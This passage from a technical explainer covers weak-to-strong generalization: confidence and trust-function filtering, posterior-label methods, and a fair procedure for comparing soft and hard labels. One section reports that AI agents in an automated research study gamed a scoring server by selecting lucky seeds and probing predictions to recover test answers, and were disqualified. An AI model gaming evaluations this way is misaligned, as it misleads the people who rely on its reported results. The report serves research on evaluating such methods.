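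The loss of difficult questions may explain it better. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy questions only. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder questions, even though they kept the training set the same size. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles did no better on the hardest puzzles than models with no fine-tuning.

Thresholding also helps less with soft labels, because unsure soft labels already have only a weak effect on the student. It should help more with hard labels, but the results were no better in chess, where the labels were hard.

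EleutherAI filtered weak labels using the student's internal activations instead of the supervisor's confidence. It trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from those activations, then dropped the 10% of labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions. Across 21 datasets, this did not consistently beat training on all the labels.

### Trust functions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues filter labels with a trust function, a small neural network that estimates the probability that a weak label is correct. It reads the supervisor's activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, because these can contain signs of a mistake that the output probability hides. The method has four steps:

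1. The supervisor answers questions whose correct answers are known, and the experimenter marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The trust function learns to predict those marks from the activations in the supervisor's last layer at the last token of its answer.
3. The supervisor answers the unlabelled questions, and the trust function scores each answer.
4. The student trains on the highest-scoring answers as hard labels.

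The first step needs labelled data, though not from the task the student will learn. For multiple-choice questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used about 100,000 labelled questions from the training set of MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions. Far fewer can be enough in chess, where a trust function trained on 1,000 labelled puzzles scored a correct label above a wrong one in 84% of random pairs, and one trained on 50,000 did so in 96%. The labelled data must come from the same kind of task, though. A trust function trained on chess ranked only 56% of pairs correctly on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get 50%.

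The table gives the test accuracy of the student, OLMo2-13B, after training on labels from the smaller OLMo2-1B. The last column gives the share of pairs that the trust function ranked correctly.

| Benchmark | All labels equally likely | Filtered by confidence | Filtered by trust | Correct answers | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 54.2 | 55.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 100.0% |
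| ARC-Easy | 88.9 | 88.9 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 99.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 99.6% |
| SciQ | 90.8 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 78.1% |
| SocialIQA | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 68.9% |
| Average | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 89.3% |

All four students trained on the same number of questions, at most 2,000 per benchmark. "All labels equally likely" means a random selection. On average, trust filtering came within 0.3 points of training on correct answers, while filtering by confidence gained only 0.4 points over random selection. Filtering by confidence worked better when the supervisor saw five worked examples before each question, which raised the average to 77.9, a gain about half as large as the trust function's.

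When Qwen3-0.6B supervised Qwen3-14B, there was much less room for improvement. The average was 86.0 with random selection, 85.7 with confidence filtering, 87.1 with trust filtering and 87.0 with correct answers.

### Possible overlap in the labelled data

Nearly 80% of the 13-billion-parameter student's average gain over random selection comes from one benchmark, OpenBookQA. The trust function ranked every pair correctly on that benchmark, although the supervisor answered only a third of the test questions correctly.

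MMLU's large training set may explain this, because it collects questions from other benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If Uzunoğlu and colleagues used it unaltered, their trust function learned from the correct answers to many of the questions it later filtered. Its scores fit this explanation: they were almost perfect on ARC and OpenBookQA and much lower on SciQ and SocialIQA. Trust functions trained on each benchmark's own labelled questions also ranked fewer pairs correctly, averaging 82% against 92% for the one trained on MMLU with the same kind of supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute that difference to MMLU's greater size.

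SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore better guides to how well trust filtering can work on a new dataset. It beat confidence filtering by 1.5 points on SciQ and 0.6 points on SocialIQA.

The mathematics and chess experiments give stronger support. In one of them, Gemma3-1B supervised Llama3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the trust function was trained on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. The student scored 45.8% before training. Its score fell to 43.0% with randomly selected labels and to 41.3% with confident labels. Trust filtering raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached when trained on correct answers.

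In chess, the trust function was trained on some puzzles and used to filter others. With Qwen3-0.6B supervising Qwen3-14B, the student solved 44.1% of test puzzles after trust filtering, 37.5% after confidence filtering and 39.9% after training on correct answers to random puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then kept the puzzles that the trust function had selected but replaced the supervisor's moves with the correct ones. That student solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, but training on random puzzles of the same difficulty did not help Qwen3-14B. OLMo2-13B benefited less from trust filtering, solving 41.5% of test puzzles compared with 54.5% after training on correct answers.

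### How many labels to keep

In the multiple-choice experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues decided how many labels to keep by counting how many of the supervisor's answers were right. That makes for a fair comparison between filters, but someone with a real weak supervisor could not do it. They suggest choosing a threshold from a small labelled sample of the new task. For each possible threshold θ, they calculate

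$$U(\theta) = \hat r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n(\theta)}} .$$

Here n(θ) is the number of sampled labels that score at least θ, and r̂(θ) is the share of them that are wrong. For a threshold chosen in advance, the true share of wrong labels is below U(θ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The experimenter picks the lowest threshold at which U(θ) is no higher than an acceptable error rate.

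In chess, they used 3,000 labelled puzzles, an acceptable error rate of 10% and δ = 0.1. The chosen threshold kept about 16% of the labels, or roughly 470 of the sampled puzzles. That makes the square-root term about 0.05, so for the threshold to qualify, no more than about 5% of those labels could be wrong. The guarantee does not strictly apply, because they chose the threshold after looking at 3,000 candidate thresholds. Correcting for that search raised the lowest achievable bound to about 15%, which would have ruled out every threshold. The error rate on puzzles outside the sample still stayed below 10%.

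The same rule works with any score, including the supervisor's confidence. Applying it before training a student would at least show whether a confidence filter removes mistakes.

### Anthropic's automated search

In the automated study mentioned earlier, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to learn chat preferences from weak labels. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the human researchers. The search took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. One method the human researchers tuned was training only on confident labels.

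Several of the agents' methods use the supervisor's probabilities in ways other than plain filtering. The simplest, a confidence curriculum that the agents called MDL Curriculum, reached a PGR of 0.68. The student first makes two passes through the half of the labels in which the supervisor is most confident, then three passes through all of the labels at half the learning rate.

This keeps the difficult questions that a threshold would discard. The student learns something about the task from the supervisor's more reliable labels before it trains on the least certain ones. In terms of the override condition, it starts the second phase with larger log-odds for many answers, and the lower learning rate limits how far the remaining labels can shift them. However, if the supervisor's confident labels contain a systematic mistake, the student learns that mistake first.

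### Preferring medium confidence

Another of the agents' methods, Overlap Density, reached 0.75 and prefers labels that are neither very confident nor very uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a two-answer label y is

$$H(y) = -y\log y - (1-y)\log(1-y) .$$

Entropy is 0 for a hard label and highest, at about 0.69, when y is 1/2. The method scores labels highest when their entropy is half that maximum, which means a probability of about 0.89 for the preferred answer. The score falls equally fast as entropy rises or falls from there, so a label with 0.99 confidence scores about the same as one with 0.67.

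The score favours labels of medium entropy because a very confident label may come from a shortcut, such as preferring the longer reply, and a very uncertain one may be noise. Ordinary confidence filtering would instead put the 0.99 label first. Medium entropy is only one of four signals in the score. The other three favour labels that a simple classifier can predict from the student's activations, labels that match those of similar examples, and examples in well-populated regions of the data. The student trains on the top-scoring half. Wen and colleagues do not report a PGR for the entropy preference alone, so the 0.75 is not evidence that it helps by itself.

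### Softening the labels that teach little

Adaptive smoothing changes the labels. The agents' version, called Epiplexity, reached 0.62. Its first step is to replace the supervisor's labels with the student's predictions. To do this, it splits the data in two, trains a copy of the student on the weak labels in each half, and has each copy label the half it was not trained on.

A fresh copy of the student then trains on these new labels, and the method records how much the loss on each example falls between the first and last time the student trains on it. A large fall suggests that the student has learned a pattern, and a small one suggests noise. The 60% of examples with the largest falls keep their labels. The method applies label smoothing to the rest, which removes a share of each label's margin.

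That share rises from 0 at the 40th percentile to 1 at the bottom. If it follows a squared curve, as the published pseudocode suggests, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.875 at the 30th percentile and 0.675 at the 10th. Smoothing, like a higher temperature, makes a wrong label easier to override but cannot reverse it.

Both this method and Overlap Density rely on labels that the student learns easily, including the supervisor's predictable mistakes. If the supervisor always prefers the longer reply, the loss should fall quickly even on examples where that reply is worse, and their wrong labels will stay sharp.

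### Overruling the supervisor with Bayes' rule

The posterior-label method, EM Posterior, can go further and reverse a label. It treats the supervisor's answer as evidence and combines it with the student's prediction before training. Its PGR was 0.78.

Let π be the student's initial probability that the correct answer is "yes". Let t be the probability that the supervisor answers "yes" when that is correct, and f the probability that it answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no". If the supervisor answers "yes", Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

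$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Take the question "Is a whale a fish?", to which the supervisor wrongly answers "yes". Suppose the student starts out giving "yes" a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that the supervisor is unreliable on questions like this one, answering "yes" to 60% of those where it is correct and 45% of those where it is not. The new label for "yes" is

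$$\frac{0.6\times 0.1}{0.6\times 0.1 + 0.45\times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.465} \approx 0.13 .$$

The supervisor's answer has barely changed the student's, and the student now trains on a label that favours "no". With a reliable supervisor, for which t is 0.95 and f is 0.05, the result would be 0.68 and the label would favour "yes". In general, the label matches the student's view when the student's odds against the supervisor's answer exceed t/f. Here those odds are 9 to 1, while t/f is 1.3 for the unreliable supervisor and 19 for the reliable one.

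The product loss combines the two models' opinions in a similar way, but takes the supervisor's probability at face value. EM Posterior estimates t and f separately for each example from four features:

- the supervisor's confidence
- the untrained student's average preference across several prompts, with the two replies in both orders
- how much that preference varies between prompts
- whether the two models agree

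It has no correct answers to learn these error rates from, so it chooses the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable given the student's preferences. It then trains the student on the new labels, uses the trained student to estimate the error rates again, and repeats the process once.

The method's weak point is its reliance on the student's initial predictions. If the student and the supervisor disagree about every question with a negation, the unlabelled data may be equally consistent with either being wrong. The method will then tend to favour the student's answers if the student is confident, even if the supervisor was right.

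Li and Cai prove a version of this limit for their linear students. They construct two possible sets of correct answers that are consistent with exactly the same unlabelled data from two supervisors. The best mixture of labels gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 under one set and 3/8 under the other. No amount of unlabelled data or trial training can show which mixture is right, so correct answers are needed. The number needed depends on the noise and on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. It does not depend on the size of the student's representation.

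### Using the student's own labels

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues use correct answers from another dataset to decide when to trust the student. The student first answers questions from ARC, a labelled set of school science questions, and learns to predict whether its answer is right. On the new task, it trains on its own answer wherever it predicts a probability above 0.8 that the answer is right. Elsewhere it trains on a label that is 90% the supervisor's and 10% an average over similar questions.

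The table gives PGR in per cent for Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B, with parts of the method removed.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak labels | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Averaging over similar questions only | 63.1 | 30.6 | 21.1 |
| Also learns to judge its own answers, labels unchanged | 64.4 | 33.1 | 29.7 |
| Uses its own answers, no averaging | 67.0 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
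| Full method | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

The full method beat all the losses that Lang and colleagues tested, including the confidence loss. On SciQ and BoolQ, however, a student that learned to judge its own answers but kept the supervisor's labels achieved at least two-thirds of the full method's gain over ordinary weak labels. Learning to judge answers involved training on correct answers, which students trained with the other losses did not receive. Replacing the supervisor's labels with the student's own added another 3 to 8 points of PGR, or less than one percentage point of accuracy on each dataset.

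Relabelling without any correct answers did not consistently help in EleutherAI's tests. In one version, the trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. In another, the new labels came from the simple classifiers used for filtering. EleutherAI's supervisor was about the same size as the one in the automated study. However, EleutherAI tested its methods on 21 datasets, whereas the agents developed theirs on one.

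One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, hardly uses the supervisor. It searches the student's activations for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, and uses the weak labels to decide which end of that direction means "right". The student then trains for one pass on the weak labels, mostly those that agree with this direction. The last stage uses no labels; it makes random changes to the student's weights and favours those that make the student's predictions confident, and consistent when the two replies swap places.

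### Reward hacking and the production trial

The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and they found ways to raise their scores without a better method. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Some recovered the test answers for the five examples they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR went up or down. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

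Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, according to its summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But even for legitimate entries, repeated scoring turns a test set into a tuning set. The agents' PGRs are the best results of a long search guided by those scores, so they probably overstate what each method would achieve on new data.

Anthropic therefore tried the two best methods on other tasks, letting the agents adjust settings but not the methods. The best reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half as high. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues blame its heavy reliance on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

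Anthropic also tried the posterior-label method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and data on which replies people found helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. For example, if the whale student had started at 0.48 for "yes" instead of 0.1, then by Bayes' rule even the unreliable supervisor's "yes" would have raised it to 0.55, and the mistaken label would have stood.

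Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they asked only for a one-token choice between replies "A" and "B". Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. The trial tested only one method, which was not the one that reached 0.97, so it is weak evidence about the others. A later study of a different problem, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), did find that agents' methods for reducing faults such as deception carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

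### Which methods need soft labels

A method may need the supervisor's probabilities to choose or correct labels, even if the student could then train on hard ones.

| Method | Use of the supervisor's probabilities | Would hard labels be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Ranks the labels | No, but the kept labels can be hard |
| Trust function | None | Yes, with access to activations and some correct answers |
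| Confidence curriculum | Ranks the labels | No, but the training labels can be hard |
| Medium-entropy preference | Ranks the labels | No, because every hard label has zero entropy |
| Adaptive smoothing | Provides the starting labels | Yes, since the student's predictions replace them |
| Posterior labels | Help estimate each label's reliability | Yes, with less information about reliability |
| The student's own labels | Provide the labels it does not replace | Yes |

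Saving the supervisor's probabilities therefore keeps all of these methods available, even for an experimenter who intends to train on hard labels. If the supervisor returns only text, sampling its answer to each question many times gives a rough estimate of the missing probabilities. If the supervisor's probabilities are almost always near 0 or 1, as with many chat models, neither the saved probabilities nor the samples will help much to separate good labels from bad. A trust function is then the better option if the experimenter can read the supervisor's activations and has correct answers to similar questions.

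## Running a fair comparison of soft and hard labels

A researcher who has saved a supervisor's probabilities can use them to make labels in every format, then train a student on each. The comparison can still be unfair, because ordinary training choices, such as using one learning rate for every student, can favour one format. Any two models also share some mistakes because some questions are hard, so a student may not have copied every mistake it shares with its supervisor.

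### The procedure

1. Split the data into four parts: questions for training the supervisor, questions for training the students, validation questions and test questions. Keep related questions, such as those about the same passage, in the same part.
2. Train one supervisor on correct answers and save its probabilities for the other three parts.
3. Turn those probabilities into soft, hard and sampled labels, and into labels at a few other temperatures, such as 0.5 and 2.
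4. For each format, try the same range of learning rates and keep the one whose student best matches the supervisor's top answers on the validation questions.
5. Train several students on each format for the same number of steps. Use the same set of random seeds for every format, so that matched students start from the same weights and see the questions in the same order.
6. For each seed, train a reference student on the correct answers to the same questions.
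7. On the test questions, count how many of the supervisor's mistakes each student repeats, and measure how far its probabilities on those questions are from the supervisor's.
8. Repeat everything with at least two more supervisors.

Soft, hard and temperature-scaled labels have the same top answer, so apart from chance, any difference between students trained on them comes from the labels' confidence. Sampled labels also change some of the answers. The extra temperatures act as a check, because if softness affects copying, a student trained at temperature 0.5 should usually fall between the soft-label and hard-label students in how much it copies.

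The last step matters because results can depend on the supervisor's random seed. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used a similar design for ordinary distillation, where students also see the correct answers. They trained ten students per setting from each of three teachers that differed only in their seed. On photos of house numbers, students of one teacher came to resemble it by almost every measure, while students of another showed little or no reliable resemblance.

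### Learning rates and stopping rules

Hard labels produce larger gradients. If a student starts undecided between two answers, its first gradient is 1/2 with a hard label, but with a soft label it is the supervisor's confidence minus 1/2. For a supervisor with an average confidence of 0.75, the hard gradients are twice as large on average. At a shared learning rate, the hard-label student may therefore copy more mistakes simply because it has moved further. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, which removes only part of this difference.

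Using the same learning rate for every fine-tuning method can distort a comparison. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of LoRA, the low-rank training method, in *Learning Rate Matters*. The best learning rates for two of them differed by a factor of ten. When each version was trained at its own best rate, all ten scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other on mathematics problems. Fewer than 30% of the 64 earlier studies they examined had tuned the learning rate. If the best rate for either label format is at the edge of the range tested, the researcher should extend the range.

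Tuning should use only weak labels, as in a real weak-to-strong project. A researcher who tuned on correct answers would tend to pick the settings at which each student copied the fewest mistakes, which could hide the problem under study. Settings can be compared across all label formats by how often the student matches the supervisor's top answers, whereas a loss computed on soft labels is not comparable with one computed on hard labels. This criterion favours settings that make students imitate the supervisor closely, so results at the other learning rates are worth reporting too.

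Stopping rules can also favour one format. Suppose each student trains until its loss on validation labels in its own format stops falling. The hard-label student may stop first, because its growing confidence raises its loss on each hard label it disagrees with. The soft-label student would then train for longer and might copy more mistakes for that reason alone. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, changing the stopping rule alone moved PGR by 10 points.

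The main comparison should train for a fixed number of steps and compare only the final models. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the ranking of two optimisers can flip late in training, as the learning rate falls. A second comparison can add early stopping, using agreement with the supervisor's top answers to decide when to stop for every label format.

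Even then, one student may have learned less than another. Comparing how often each student matches the supervisor's correct answers helps to detect this. A student that repeats fewer of the supervisor's mistakes but also matches fewer of its correct answers may just need more training.

### Softness without information

Soft labels are less extreme than hard ones on average, and they show which answers the supervisor was unsure of. To separate the effects of these differences, a researcher can add a format in which every label has the supervisor's average confidence. If that average is 0.8, the supervisor's top answer gets 0.8 on every question.

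Mason-Williams and colleagues ran a related control, replacing the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. The students also trained on the correct answers, so the control amounted to label smoothing. On small photos in 200 classes, these students reached 65.7% accuracy at the best setting. Students that used the teacher's real probabilities reached at most 64.4%, and students trained without either set of probabilities reached 64.0%. An improvement from soft labels therefore doesn't prove that the student learned anything from the supervisor's confidence.

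### Measuring answers and confidence separately

Error agreement covers only the student's answers. The average KL divergence on the supervisor's mistakes measures whether the student also reproduces the supervisor's confidence in them. If W is the set of test questions the supervisor gets wrong, p is its distribution and q is the student's, this average is

$$D = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x\in W} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big) .$$

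The two measures can point in opposite directions, as on the whale question, where the supervisor gave "yes" 0.6.

| Student's probability for "yes" | Repeats the mistake? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Yes | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.56 |

The student at 0.95 repeats the supervisor's mistake, yet its divergence is about 12 times that of the student that overrides the mistake. Hard-label students will often show this pattern. Soft-label students are trained to have low divergence, so a lower divergence is not evidence that they repeat more wrong answers.

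### Correcting for shared difficulty

Researchers who compare models' errors have long had to deal with agreement that would occur even if neither model had learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of questions, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%.

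A common correction is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced to compare image classifiers with people. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, c<sub>obs</sub>, and the share expected if their mistakes were independent, c<sub>exp</sub>:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}} .$$

Error consistency removes the agreement that follows from accuracy alone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that uncorrected overlap mostly reflects how accurate the models are. But error consistency does not remove the effect of hard questions, which models tend to get wrong whether or not one learned from the other. The reference student can be used to correct for this because it never saw a weak label.

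In a hypothetical test of 1,000 two-answer questions, the supervisor makes 300 mistakes and the reference student makes 60 of the same mistakes. If the student also gets 40 of the other 700 questions wrong, its error consistency with the supervisor is 0.18, even though it copied none of its errors from the supervisor.

Let e be a student's error agreement and g the reference student's. If the student copied a share c of the mistakes and answered the rest as the reference student would, then e = c + (1 − c)g. Solving for c gives the excess error agreement:

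$$c = \frac{e-g}{1-g} .$$

| Training labels | Mistakes repeated | Error agreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 180 of 300 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 156 of 300 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers | 60 of 300 | 0.20 | 0 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for error consistency. If two models have the same accuracy, and one copies the other's responses with some probability and otherwise responds independently, their error consistency equals that probability. When the accuracies differ, error consistency also depends on that difference, which is another reason to prefer the reference student here.

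Some studies subtract the reference without dividing by 1 − g. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a student's agreement with its teacher minus that of a student trained on ordinary labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues also subtract, and find that distillation often raises agreement with the teacher's mistakes more than agreement with its correct answers. Part of that difference may arise because agreement on correct answers starts higher and has less room to rise. Suppose a control student already matches 90% of a teacher's correct answers and 50% of its mistakes. A distilled student that matches 95% and 75% gains 5 points on correct answers and 25 on mistakes, but each gain is half of the possible increase.

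A more direct count uses only the questions that the supervisor gets wrong and the reference student gets right. In real data from Goel and colleagues, students trained on weak labels with the confidence loss answered 71.9% of these questions correctly. Most of the tasks came from the two-answer set used by Burns and colleagues, where a wrong answer to one of these questions matches the supervisor's, so the students repeated roughly 28% of these mistakes.

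Neither correction proves that a student copied, because wrong labels can make a student worse in general, so that it makes more mistakes of every kind, including some of the supervisor's. Stanton and colleagues deal with a similar problem by training another student from an independent teacher and comparing that student with the first teacher. A researcher with three supervisors can make this comparison without extra training, by scoring each student against the other two supervisors as well as its own. If the student repeats the other supervisors' mistakes almost as often as its own supervisor's, little of the excess is copying.

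### A paired test

The soft-label student in the example repeats 24 more mistakes than the hard-label student. Both answered the same 300 questions, so the test should use the questions on which they differ. Suppose both repeat 130 of the mistakes, neither repeats 94, only the soft-label student repeats 50, and only the hard-label student repeats 26. McNemar's test compares the last two numbers:

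$$z = \frac{50-26}{\sqrt{50+26}} \approx 2.75 .$$

If the two students were equally likely to repeat mistakes, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.6% of the time. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) gives a version of the test with a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Here that version gives ((24 − 1)/√76)² = 6.96, still well above the usual threshold of 3.84. Subtracting the same reference from both students does not change the result, because it cancels out of the difference.

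A test that ignored the pairing would give a z of only 1.97, and Dietterich advises against using it. He found that McNemar's test is the only one of the five he studied that has an acceptable false-alarm rate when each algorithm can be run only once.

The number of supervisor mistakes limits the comparison's precision, however many test questions there are. In the example, the 95% interval for the difference in excess runs from about 0.03 to 0.17, treating the reference student's score as fixed. With 100 mistakes and the same proportions, z would fall to about 1.6. Klein and colleagues found that many published differences in error consistency between vision models were too small to distinguish from noise.

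McNemar's test also compares only two particular trained students. Dietterich warns that it does not measure variation from the choice of training set or from randomness in training. Suppose the differences in excess for five matched pairs are 0.10, 0.04, 0.13, −0.02 and 0.09. Their average is 0.068. A paired t-test gives t ≈ 2.6, below the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level with five pairs, even though the first pair alone would have looked convincing.

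Pooling the questions from all five pairs would not solve this, because it would count the same 300 questions five times. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat each matched pair as one observation and use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs, that test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.06, so reaching significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six pairs.

### Sorting by the supervisor's confidence

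The overall count can hide opposite effects. Here are the same invented mistakes in three groups:

| Supervisor's confidence | Mistakes | Repeated by soft-label student | Repeated by hard-label student | Repeated by reference student | Excess, soft | Excess, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 100 | 42 | 48 | 16 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 100 | 60 | 52 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
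| 0.85 to 1 | 100 | 78 | 56 | 24 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

In this example, soft labels pass on fewer of the unsure mistakes but many more of the confident ones. That could happen if the student treats similar questions alike, since a confident soft label outweighs several unsure ones. But the gap in the first row is only six questions. If the students differ on 26 questions in that group, z is about −1.2, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If they also differ on 26 questions in the last group, z is 4.3 there.

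The researcher should break down the KL divergence by the same groups, and should fix the group boundaries before seeing the results. Naming one main comparison in advance also helps, because testing every format in every group will produce some differences by chance.

### Results that are easy to misread

A student can be more accurate than another without correcting more of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose two students each repeat 156 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes, but one gets 100 of the other 700 questions wrong and the other only 40. Their accuracies are 74.4% and 80.4%. Their error agreement is the same, and the second student is more accurate because it kept more of the supervisor's correct answers.

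In a comparison of losses, better calibration can look like fewer copied mistakes. If one student assigns a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and another assigns it 0.99, the first has a much lower loss against the correct answer. Both are still wrong, so counts of copied mistakes will show no difference.

Finally, soft and hard labels may give the same result because the supervisor is so confident that the two are nearly identical. Before training, the researcher should check the supervisor's confidence on the student's training questions and on the test questions the supervisor gets wrong. If that confidence is nearly always above 0.99, as it is with some chat models, equal results are no evidence that using soft labels is harmless.
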